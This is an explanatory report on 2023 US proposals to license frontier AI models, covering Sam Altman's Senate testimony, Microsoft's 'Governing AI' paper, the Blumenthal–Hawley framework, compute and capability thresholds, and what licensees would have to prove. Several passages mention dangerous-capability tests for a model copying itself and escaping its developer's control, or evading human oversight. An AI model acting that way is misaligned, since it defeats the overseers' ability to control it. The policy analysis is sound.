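# Industry Support for Licensing Frontier AI in the United States in 2023

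## The hearing, the Microsoft paper and the Senate framework of 2023

Licensing frontier AI would require developers to get the government's permission before training or releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. No federal law in the United States required such permission in 2023, but the proposal won some prominent backers between May and September. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported a license in Senate testimony on May 16. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, endorsed his call in a policy paper on May 25. In early September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, put a licensing regime first in their outline of a federal AI law.

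OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time, in March 2023. Early in May 2023, the President and Vice President discussed AI with OpenAI, and the White House asked AI companies for safety commitments. The hearing on May 16 was the first in a series that Blumenthal and Hawley planned as chair and ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written, read in a voice that software had cloned from his floor speeches. Altman testified with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a critic of the AI industry.

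The subcommittee met on AI again on September 12, days after the two senators had published their outline. The witnesses were Brad Smith, Microsoft's president; William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted the first AI Insight Forum the next day.

### What separates a license from weaker duties

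People who discussed AI rules in 2023 often used "license", "registration" and "reporting" as if the words were interchangeable. They describe different powers.

Under a licensing system, a developer must get an agency's permission before it acts. The agency examines the developer's application and can refuse it or revoke the license later. At the May hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the full Judiciary Committee, explained the idea by comparing it to nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a reactor because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plants and governs how operators build them.

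Registration requires a developer to tell the government about a model. Once it has filed the required information, the developer may go ahead even if the agency disapproves or does not respond. Under a license, it would have to wait for approval.

A reporting duty applies when a particular event occurs. In an example from Microsoft's paper, a datacenter operator would notify a regulator when a customer used computing power on the scale of a large training run. Accidents and near misses can also trigger reports. A voluntary pledge is weaker still, because the company chooses the terms and can change them. In May 2023 Microsoft pledged to the White House that it would apply the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency.

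Laws often combine these instruments. A licensing statute will usually make license holders register their models and report accidents, so a proposal that mentions registration may still be a licensing proposal. It is one if the government could refuse permission.

### Altman's testimony, May 16

Altman put his views to the subcommittee in writing and in speech, and the two differ. The written version, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, is mostly about OpenAI: its corporate structure, its customers, the six months it spent evaluating GPT-4 before release. Licensing comes near the end, among three suggestions to government, and takes up one sentence of 36 words. The government, he wrote, "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, along with incentives to comply. A legislator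 could satisfy that sentence with a strong regime or a weak one, because of the "or". The same pair returns in his second suggestion, where he asked for a process to update safety standards for systems "subject to license or registration". Only the third suggestion, on international cooperation, has licensing alone. Nowhere did he ask for an agency, and he did not mention withdrawing a license. (OpenAI's website gives June 22 as the submission date, but the notes cite pages that the company had consulted on May 14 and 15.)

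According to the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he dropped registration in his spoken opening statement and referred to "licensing and testing requirements", which sounds stricter. But he used a weaker verb, saying that the government "might consider" these requirements, and offered them as an example of what it could do.

Altman was firmer under questioning. Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a license, and Altman answered, "Yes. We've been calling for this." He said he would be enthusiastic about an agency to oversee the work, and he agreed with Graham that it should clearly have the power to issue and revoke licenses.

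A few minutes later Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the witnesses to grant him three assumptions. Many members of Congress did not understand AI; their ignorance might not stop them from regulating it badly; and a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone. He then asked each witness for two or three reforms, in plain English, that they would enact as "queen or king for a day". Montgomery spoke about disclosure and about defining the highest-risk uses. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, a monitoring agency with the power to recall products, and money for safety research. Altman's answer also had three parts:

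1. He would form a new agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", can take the license away, and ensures that developers comply with safety standards.
2. He would write those standards around dangerous-capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do a specified harmful thing. His example was a model that copies itself and escapes from its developer's control. A model would have to pass specific tests before anyone could deploy it.
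3. He would require independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency say whether a model meets the stated safety thresholds, down to its percentage score on a given question.

In these 155 or so words, Altman gave his most definite account of a license at the hearing, but the questioning may have shaped it. Kennedy's question was hypothetical and demanded a quick answer. Minutes earlier, Graham had asked about an agency that could revoke licenses, and Altman's phrasing closely follows his. Still, Altman could have named any reform, and he put the agency first. Graham's style of questioning did not force him to agree either. Graham pressed Montgomery harder, and she told him that she did not think a new agency was necessary, allowing only that some AI tools might "potentially" need a license. Altman therefore chose to agree, though senators had supplied part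 of what he agreed to.

Altman also indicated that the license he supported before the Senate was for models that did not yet exist. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, said that she could not picture a licensing scheme that could regulate such a vast tool. Altman replied that the scheme was not meant for "what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human abilities. He said that this might take a long time and that he was not sure.

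### Microsoft's paper, May 25

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper with a foreword by Smith, the company's vice chair and president. The paper sets out a five-point program for governments and then describes the company's internal rules. Licensing falls under the third point (pp. 19–22), where Microsoft recalls Altman's testimony of the week before and writes, "we endorse that call and support the establishment of a new regulator". The foreword also supports a new government agency as the best body to implement new law for "highly capable" models, Microsoft's term for frontier models.

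Microsoft's paper endorsed licensing at greater length than Altman had. It discussed three tasks: deciding which models the license covers, deciding what an applicant must show, and enforcing the result. It also proposed a second license, which Altman had not mentioned, for operators of the datacenters where developers test and run these models. The paper distinguished licensing from registration. It treated a license as permission, describing what a developer must do "to obtain a license to develop or deploy" a model. Registration appeared separately, in a proposal for a national registry where the public could look up high-risk AI systems already in use.

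The paper is less firm about what Microsoft itself would do. Under the title "Microsoft commitments to an AI licensing regime", the company promised to share its specialized knowledge so that governments can set the threshold, to support governments as they define the requirements, and to support enforcement. All three promises depend on a government acting first. Elsewhere in the paper, Microsoft made promises that needed no legislation and that outsiders could check within a year or so. It would work over the summer to implement the NIST framework, have experts independent of its product teams test high-risk systems before deployment, and publish a yearly transparency report. A promise to support a regime that Congress has not created is much harder to break, so it is weaker evidence of the company's intentions.

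Microsoft ended the licensing pages by calling their contents "early ideas" that would need further development and noting that OpenAI would have its own contributions. That description seems accurate, because the pages set out the parts of a licensing regime and some reasoning about each, but not the numbers, deadlines or penalties that a statute would need.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September

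The third document came from two senators, who could introduce legislation. Sources differ by a day on its date. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) described the framework on September 7, and AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) gives the same date, but Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) puts the announcement on September 8. Most likely the text was out a day before the formal announcement.

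The Senate framework is a short outline of principles with no legal force. The copy that Senator Blumenthal's office published has five headings: licensing, legal liability for harms, national security, transparency, and protection of consumers and children. The licensing paragraph is 131 words long, including its heading. An independent body would oversee developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" (the senators' example was GPT-4) and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It could audit companies, and developers would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents.

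The two senators' framework uses "should be required" where Altman's testimony has the weaker "should consider". But it is unclear exactly what they would require, because the paragraph mixes registration and licensing, which the earlier definitions separate. Its heading calls for a "Licensing Regime", but its first sentence obliges companies to "register". The second sentence makes registration of information one part of the "licensing requirements", and the third refers to companies "seeking licenses". Readers interpreted the paragraph differently. Akin Gump summarized it for clients as a duty to register with an oversight body, while the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, which supported the proposal, described a license that companies would have to apply for and receive.

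The second reading fits the text better. A company does not "seek" a registration, and attaching conditions to a license would make little sense if the body had to grant one to everyone who filed. But the senators did not write that the body could reject an applicant, or that a company without a license would have to stop.

Blumenthal called the framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections", according to Inside Privacy, and told a Connecticut news outlet that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. Analysts at CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, pointed out that someone would have to define the key elements of the scheme before the government could license AI developers properly.

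### How firm each endorsement was

| Text | Kind of document | Length on licensing | License or registration | New agency | Power to withdraw the license |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, written testimony | Statement for a hearing | One sentence | Either | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Altman, opening statement | Sworn speech | One sentence | License, with testing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
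| Altman, answer to Kennedy | Sworn reply to a hypothetical question | About 155 words | License | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Company policy paper | About three pages | License | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Outline of a future law | 131 words | Both, mixed together | Yes, "independent oversight body" | Not mentioned |

In the table, the power to revoke a license appears only in Altman's spoken answer to a senator. The prepared texts omit it from their passages on licensing, although it is half of what distinguishes a license from a filing requirement. Over the four months, the prepared texts went from presenting licensing as something government might consider to something companies should be required to do, but they did not become correspondingly more detailed. Microsoft's treatment, in May, was the longest, and the senators' paragraph is shorter than Altman's reply to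 Kennedy.

Anyone drafting a statute from these texts would have had to work out which models it covered, what a developer had to prove, how officials would catch a developer who trained a model without permission, and which agency would employ those officials. Senator Richard Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said at the May hearing that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Yet within four months, OpenAI's chief executive had called for licensing and Microsoft, his company's largest corporate partner, had endorsed the idea. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had also included it in a joint framework. Political conditions in 2023 made that agreement possible.

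## Which AI models would have needed a license

Licensing frontier models requires defining which models count as frontier, and neither Altman, nor Microsoft, nor the two senators wrote a definition that an official could have applied. At the May hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, told Altman that any law would need a section defining what it regulated, and asked him to "take a stab at it".

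Altman described two ways to decide which models would need a license, according to a rush transcript that Tech Policy Press published that day. The easier way, he said, was a compute threshold. Congress would set a number of arithmetic operations, and a developer who planned to use more than that to train a model would need a license. The number would have to go up or down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. Altman preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. Any model with certain abilities, which he left the senators to choose, would need a license.

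Ossoff asked Altman for examples of capabilities that should require a license. Altman offered to send some to his office later, but Ossoff told him to give his opinion anyway, since Altman was not making law. Altman then named the ability to persuade or manipulate people into changing their behavior or beliefs, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. It would be unfair to treat an answer given under pressure as a draft statute, but it is more specific about capabilities than Microsoft's paper or the senators' framework.

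The choice between compute and capability also affects when a license can apply. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, from the number and speed of its chips and how long it will run them, but it cannot measure a model's abilities until the model exists. Microsoft conceded in its May paper that larger models had shown abilities nobody predicted, and that despite testing it had sometimes learned a model's outer limits only after a controlled release to users. An agency could therefore use a capability threshold to control release, but to control training it would have to guess which models would cross the threshold. Altman and Microsoft wanted the license to cover development as well as release.

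### The developers Altman wanted to leave out

Before giving Ossoff a threshold, Altman said the law should not burden smaller companies, open-source models (which anyone can download, run and modify) or researchers working at a smaller scale, though he acknowledged that some rules might still apply to them.

These categories overlap only in part. A large company can publish an open model, and a small one with rich backers can train a very capable model. A drafter would have to decide whether the exemption depended on the developer's size, the model's openness or its capability. Altman's closing words to Ossoff suggest capability, because he tied start-ups and the open-source community to "less capable" models, which could proceed under a different framework. If he meant that, an open model above the threshold would need a license like any other. He did not say so, or discuss how a license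 would apply to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Sam Altman of OpenAI expected few companies to need a license. He told Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that only a few would have the resources to train true frontier models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record. He wanted "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors" and said new rules should preserve the start-ups that were creating their own models. Many other young companies were building products on OpenAI's models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Those companies would presumably have needed no license of their own, since OpenAI would have held it. This exemption later mattered in the debate over whether licensing would protect the leading firms from competition.

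### A license for models that did not exist

Altman told Senator Hirono that he would reserve the license for models approaching artificial general intelligence, which would have narrowed the group much further. Hirono objected that by the time anyone was talking about such systems, they would be talking about major harms. Altman conceded her point that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without a licensing scheme.

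When Hawley asked that day about a six-month pause in development, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He also said he saw no sign that training the next model would be dangerous in itself. Taken literally, his position was that a federal license should exist but would have covered no model on the market in May 2023, and perhaps none in training at OpenAI.

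How long that would have lasted depends on which of his statements one uses. He told Hirono that artificial general intelligence might take a long time, but near the end of the hearing he told Blumenthal that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. A law based on his answer to Ossoff would have avoided the question, because developers would have needed a license as soon as a model crossed the threshold, regardless of anyone's views on artificial general intelligence.

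### Microsoft's move from compute to capability

Microsoft proposed that governments start with a compute threshold, as the best option available, and replace it "in short order" with a capability threshold. In its paper, Microsoft called compute a "tractable proxy" for what a model can do, but an imperfect one that was unlikely to last, because better algorithms or new designs would let developers do more with less compute. The company did not specify an amount of compute or list the capabilities that would count.

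It did describe two kinds of ability that such a list might contain. Some would indicate high performance in areas that matter to safety and security, which is close to Altman's example of biological agents. Others would be breakthroughs that people "need to better understand before proceeding further". Under this much looser criterion, a model could need a license because nobody yet understood it, even if nobody had found a danger in it.

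The planned change of threshold might also have affected whether GPT-4 needed a license. Microsoft used GPT-4 as its example of the new class of highly capable models, and any compute threshold aimed at the frontier in 2023 would probably have been low enough to include it. But the same paper reported that outside testers from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous abilities such as evading human oversight, and had concluded that neither model was capable enough to do such things. If Congress had then replaced the compute threshold with a list of dangerous abilities, GPT-4 might no longer have needed a license, depending on what the list contained.

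Microsoft treated AI in critical infrastructure separately. It suggested four features that governments could look for: the system makes decisions affecting large networks, it directs physical inputs and outputs, it operates with some autonomy, and it could cause harm on a large scale. An office assistant or a customer-service program at a power company would not be covered. Microsoft proposed that operators run covered systems only in licensed datacenters. A fairly simple program controlling a water supply could therefore have had to run in a licensed datacenter even if its model did not need a license.

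### GPT-4, facial recognition and the senators' wider scope

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, in the copy that AGORA preserves, sorts models by kind rather than by compute or capability. One group is general-purpose models like GPT-4, and the other is models "used in high-risk situations." The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Oversight of AI*, interpreted this to mean that developers in both groups would have to register and seek a license. The framework included no exemption for small companies or open-source developers.

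The senators named GPT-4, so their proposal covered the kind of existing product that Altman had told Hirono he was not talking about. They also named facial recognition, which has nothing to do with the frontier. A facial-recognition model can be small and old, and its risk comes from who uses it and on whom. At the May hearing, IBM's Montgomery had asked Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Hirono objected that the same tool could write a funny joke or help someone commit election fraud, and she did not see how a rule about uses would separate the two. The senators dealt with this by including general-purpose models whatever their use, and other models according to their use.

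The framework requires the developer to register, but whether a model is "used in high-risk situations" depends on how the customer uses it. A company might sell the same face-matching model to a phone maker for unlocking handsets and to a police force for searching crowds. The framework does not specify whether the developer would need a license before the first sale, only after the police bought the model, or only for the police version.

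At the September hearing, Blumenthal described the regime as one for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development", which blurs the framework's distinction between general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Smith, speaking for Microsoft, went beyond the company's May paper by backing licenses for "uses in high-risk scenarios" as well as for advanced models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. In the paper, Microsoft had proposed to deal with most applications through existing law, such as the discrimination laws that already applied to a bank using AI to decide on mortgages. Smith did limit the idea, saying that the Food and Drug Administration should keep approving drugs and develop its own ability to assess AI.

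Nvidia's Dally also spoke of licensing on September 12, but for nearly the opposite group of systems from Altman's. He said that AI services in high-risk sectors could face enhanced licensing and certification when necessary. On frontier models, he called the fear of an uncontrollable artificial general intelligence science fiction. Senators who heard executives and chief scientists speak of licensing that year could therefore have overestimated how much they agreed.

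The table applies the May and September proposals to five kinds of system. Several entries are inferences from what each party wrote or said, since no party applied its proposal to specific systems.

| System | Altman, May testimony | Microsoft, May paper | Blumenthal and Hawley, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as sold in 2023 | No, on his answer to Hirono | Apparently yes | Yes, named as an example |
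| Facial recognition for police | No | No model license; existing law on uses | Yes, named as an example |
| Small open-source chatbot | No, a different framework | No | Unclear; "sophisticated" has no definition |
| AI controlling a power grid | Only if the model crosses the threshold | Licensed datacenter; model license only if highly capable | Probably, as a high-risk use |
| Model far more capable than GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

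Only the models in the last row would clearly have needed a license under every proposal, and no such model was on sale at the time. The companies' proposals would have left out facial recognition, which the senators wanted to include. There was also disagreement over GPT-4, which was the most prominent AI product in the country.

### What a compute threshold would have meant in practice

Of these approaches, only compute can be worked out with arithmetic. Microsoft's paper describes a single system that the company built in Iowa for OpenAI to develop the GPT models. It has more than 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training, but the paper does not name the chip. This example assumes exactly 10,000 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the figure for Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. That speed is too high if the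 machine still had the chips it opened with in March of that year.

1. Together the chips could reach 3.12 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
2. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other. At one-third of peak speed, the machine would manage about 1.04 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
3. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a 90-day run would take roughly 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

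Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. On the assumptions above, the Iowa machine would have needed more than seven months to do that much. If Congress had set the threshold at 10²⁵, a 90-day run on that machine would not have needed a license, but a run of about 112 days would have. At one-half of peak speed instead of one-third, the machine would have reached the threshold well before day 90. A statute would therefore have to specify whether developers must count the operations their chips performed or the number the chips could have performed. It would also have to specify whether to count failed runs and any later training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Otherwise, two developers could do the same work and report different totals.

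President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers did not need approval, so this was not a licensing requirement. They had to report their training activities, how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

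The order followed much the same sequence Microsoft had recommended. It defined the models of concern by their abilities, including helping non-experts make biological weapons, and used the compute figures as a stand-in until the Commerce Department wrote technical criteria. Epoch estimated that GPT-4 had used about a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The hypothetical Iowa machine would have needed about three years to reach the threshold. The first federal threshold, like the license Altman described to Hirono, therefore applied to the next generation of models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

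### How a fixed number ages

Altman and Microsoft both warned that a compute threshold would go out of date, and developments since 2023 support them. GPT-4 was the first model known to have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models, in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* (2025). A license threshold set at that level would have covered one known model when OpenAI released GPT-4 and dozens about two years later, many of them well behind the frontier by then.

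Meanwhile developers needed less compute to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute required for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a developer could match GPT-4's performance after two years with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth of GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵. The Iowa machine would finish in four weeks. At the fast end of the range it would need eight days. At the slow end it would need around ten weeks, and the model would still fall below the 10²⁵ line. These figures assume that the past trend continues, and the study measured how well models predict text, not their ability to do harm.

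A fixed compute threshold would cover more and more ordinary models over time, while missing models trained with less compute that would have been worrying enough to license when Congress set it. Altman said the threshold could go "up or down", which allows for either problem, but the same adjustment cannot fix both. To watch whichever models are most advanced at the time, an agency should raise the threshold as the industry grows. To control a particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen, it should lower the threshold, because the compute needed to produce that danger falls each year. Advocates in 2023 discussed both purposes without choosing between them. Microsoft wanted to regulate the small number of models "redefining the frontier", which implies a rising threshold, while Altman's biological example implies a falling one.

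Developers have also learned to improve a trained model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. A threshold on training compute does not count this additional computation.

### Altman's two capabilities, tested

Whether capability thresholds would have aged better depends on how precisely Congress would have defined the capability. OpenAI applied its own biological threshold in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. A model is High if it could meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and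 was applying the label as a precaution.

Altman's 2023 threshold for a license was whether a model could help with *novel* biological agents. OpenAI's policy puts enabling an expert to develop a novel threat at a higher level, "Critical", which the company did not assign to ChatGPT agent. So if Congress had copied Altman's wording into law, ChatGPT agent would probably not have needed a license on biological grounds, even though OpenAI thought it risky enough to need special safeguards. If Congress had left out the word "novel", whether ChatGPT agent needed a license would have depended on whether the law required one when a developer could not rule a capability out, or only when someone had shown that the capability existed. OpenAI could settle that question for itself by being cautious, but a licensing agency would have to write a rule, which companies could challenge.

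Persuasion, as Altman phrased it, is a worse threshold because it has no minimum. Almost any fluent text changes some readers' minds. On the day Altman proposed the threshold, the subcommittee already had evidence that chatbots could do so, in a paper attached to Marcus's testimony. The paper, not yet peer reviewed, reported that language models with built-in opinions shifted their users' views. Altman had also told Hawley that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. A law with his persuasion threshold would therefore have required a license for models already on the market in May 2023, which contradicts what he told Hirono.

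The law could set a minimum by requiring a license only for models that changed more minds than skilled people, such as professional canvassers. An agency could run that test, but it would have to choose the people, the topic and the length of the conversation, and a developer whose model scored near the minimum might dispute each choice. Licensing would have begun at once under Altman's wording, but under this test it would have begun only after a model had outperformed the experts.

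Marcus raised another problem for any capability threshold, which is that a model can gain new abilities after its release. OpenAI had recently released plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, and within weeks outside programmers had built Auto-GPT, open-source software that gives a model access to the internet and to source code. OpenAI did not make Auto-GPT, but Marcus said its cybersecurity risks frightened him. Neither he nor Altman said whether the company that trained a model or the programmers who connected it to something new would have to apply for a license if it gained a dangerous ability this way. Marcus was inclined to judge systems by their reach. He was willing to see them released to a million or even ten million people, but wanted an outside review before a company offered one to a hundred million. An agency could count users far more easily than it could measure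 persuasion, but this rule would not have covered a dangerous model that only a few people could use.

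## What developers would have had to prove to get a license

A threshold would only have determined which developers had to apply. To decide an application, an agency would also have needed a list of things for the developer to show and, for each one, a pass mark, someone to run the test, a deadline for the decision, and a rule for inconclusive evidence. That last rule sets the burden of proof. If the developer carries the burden, an unclear result means no license, but if the agency carries it, the developer can go ahead.

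The backers of licensing in 2023 named many conditions and broadly agreed on them, especially on testing before release, but they set almost no standards for passing and no deadlines.

### Altman's tests, and how a model would pass them

In his written testimony, Altman said companies should test models internally and externally before release and publish the results. He also told Kennedy that models should have to pass specific tests, with outside experts confirming their percentage scores. Altman wanted numerical pass marks, which neither Microsoft nor the senators asked for, but he did not suggest a number.

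Altman's example, a model that copies itself to other computers, illustrates how hard the number would be to set. A model passes this kind of test by failing at the task. That result is hard to trust, because a model can also fail when testers write poor instructions, give it the wrong tools or stop too early. A developer that wants a license has little reason to test more thoroughly. Independent auditors would help if they ran the tests themselves, but Altman's wording would also have let them rely on the developer's own results.

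A test would also need enough attempts to detect a rare ability. Suppose a model can copy itself in 2% of attempts, each independent of the others. It would have about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of failing all 20 attempts in a test, so it would usually pass. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, a tester would need to see about 300 attempts without a success (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%). An agency would have to choose an acceptable rate, a level of confidence and a number of attempts, and decide who pays for the testing.

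A test can measure what a model is able to do or what it does when asked. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript of the May hearing, Altman told Ossoff that the law should limit both. Most of the figures he gave the Senate were about behavior. He wrote that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content that OpenAI's policies disallowed, and was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to such requests. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen but reliably declined to would do well on those measures and fail a test of dangerous capabilities.

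### What OpenAI sent the government in June

Altman had promised to send Kennedy a long list of other important tests and had offered to follow up with Ossoff on capabilities. OpenAI made two public submissions the following month.

On June 12, 2023, OpenAI submitted its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked in April how to hold AI developers accountable. The company supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. It wrote that licensees could be required to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security and safeguards. It added that many of the practices NTIA was considering could become license requirements, but it did not choose among them.

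Four weeks after the hearing, the company also acknowledged gaps in Altman's proposal for independent audits. It wrote that the process of selecting auditors with suitable expertise and incentives needed more clarity, and that the expectations to assess models against were "an open area of exploration".

The comment usefully suggested requiring a license for models likely to be more capable than "models previously shown to be safe". American medical device regulation has a similar shortcut, which often lets a manufacturer sell a new device after showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. OpenAI's version would have let an agency ignore models that offered nothing new and concentrate on the rest. But it required someone to have first shown that the older models were safe, and for GPT-4 the public evidence came mostly from OpenAI and from outside testers it had selected.

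Ten days later, in *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) answered written questions from Kennedy and three other senators. Kennedy had asked for a list of the dangerous-capability evaluations that OpenAI used. Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, the safety document that OpenAI had published with the model in March, and pointed to its list of safety challenges and 17 pages on evaluations. This answered Kennedy's question, but it covered tests that OpenAI had already run on one model.

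Kennedy had also asked for a list of tests that a model must pass before deployment. Altman instead described OpenAI's process. The company tested completely new models extensively and ran only some of the tests on small updates. A safety board reviewed models likely to have much greater or more novel abilities than earlier ones. For some risks the company set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a category. For others it judged whether its understanding of the risk had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. Altman did not disclose any of the targets.

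Experienced staff can sensibly use convergence to decide whether more testing is worthwhile, but it would be a poor rule for a license, because a developer that looked less carefully would stop finding surprises sooner.

When Senator Durbin asked which guardrails or regulations Altman supported, Altman repeated word for word his answer to Kennedy's opening question about what Congress should consider. That answer included the NTIA comment's sentence about what licensees could have to do, but left open how to define the models and how to spare smaller firms. It omitted the independent audits from his May answer, so Altman gave Kennedy only part of what he had promised. The document contains no reply to Ossoff, and the public submissions did not give him a list of capabilities, though OpenAI may have written to his office separately.

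### Microsoft's checkpoints and the senators' programs

Microsoft proposed conditions covering a model's whole life. Before release, developers would give advance notice of large training runs, assess the model for dangerous or "breakthrough" abilities, have internal and external experts test it extensively, and go through several checkpoints along the way. After release, they would keep monitoring the model to make sure that its safeguards worked and that people remained in control of it.

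Advance notice of a training run is the easiest of these requirements to meet and to verify. Microsoft did not propose how far ahead developers should give notice, which would determine what an agency could do with it. A week would allow the agency to do little more than record the notice, while three months would give it time to question the developer's plans and ask for changes. Even then, the requirement would amount to registration unless the agency could also stop the run.

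Microsoft did not explain whether a developer would need approval to continue training past a checkpoint, so the checkpoints could have been a formality or the strictest condition in any of the proposals. If approval was required, a review of even a month at each checkpoint could have left thousands of expensive chips idle, and OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 had taken more than six months. The agency could have let training continue during its review, but the model might then have reached the next checkpoint before the agency ruled on the last one.

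Microsoft wanted the release decision to depend on both the assessed risk and how well users, regulators and others could manage the remaining risk. A chart in its paper describes licensing deployment "for permitted uses", so an agency might have approved a model for one purpose and refused it for another. The outcome could also have depended on factors outside the developer's control, such as whether hospital regulators were ready for the model.

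Microsoft set its highest standard for a different group of systems, those that control critical infrastructure, writing that it should be "provable" that humans can remain in control of them at all times. The paper illustrates the idea with Elisha Otis, who in 1854 cut the cable of his own elevator above a crowd so that everyone could see the safety brake catch it. A power grid operator might do something comparable by shutting off the AI and running the grid by hand, but in 2023 nobody had an equally convincing way to show that a chatbot could not help someone trying to poison people.

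The senators' text, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, makes a license depend on the developer "maintaining" its programs for risk, testing, data and incidents. Under a literal reading, a developer with a well-run testing program would meet the condition even if its tests had found something alarming, because the text does not tie the license to the results. The senators probably expected the oversight body to look at the results, which it could have done through its power to audit applicants.

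One practical argument for conditions of this kind is that an inspector can check whether a company has a testing program, with staff, records and a procedure for reporting bad news, before scientists agree on what the tests should be. A first-time applicant, however, could only have promised to report incidents, because it would have had no released model to report on. Neither Altman nor Microsoft listed data governance, meaning control over what data a developer collects and how it uses them, as a condition for a model license. The senators did not say who would run the tests. In a separate section on transparency, they wanted developers to give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate a model's performance, which might have supplied an outside check.

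### Standards in "Frontier AI Regulation"

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) discussed standards in more detail than any of the endorsements. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers, and the paper includes a notice that their employers did not necessarily agree with it.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" treated licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards. Another was to let a supervisory authority find and punish developers that broke them. The standards could be identical in both cases, but a developer seeking a license would have to show beforehand that it met them, while under supervision it could release a model and wait for the authority to object. The paper considered licensing for deployment and "potentially" for development.

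Anderljung and colleagues proposed four minimum standards:

1. Developers should assess risks thoroughly, with tests both for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, which is how far people can make the model behave as they intend.
2. They should bring in external experts to examine their models.
3. They should follow a standard protocol that links the assessed risk to what happens next, from unrestricted release, through release with added safeguards, to no release.
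4. They should repeat the assessment when they learn something significant about a model already in use, and update its safeguards.

The endorsements did not include the protocol in the third item. Altman proposed that a model must pass its tests, and Microsoft proposed that deployment should reflect the level of risk, but neither suggested a fixed scale of consequences that a developer could check before seeing its results. The paper proposed such a scale but did not specify which findings would lead to safeguards and which to a ban.

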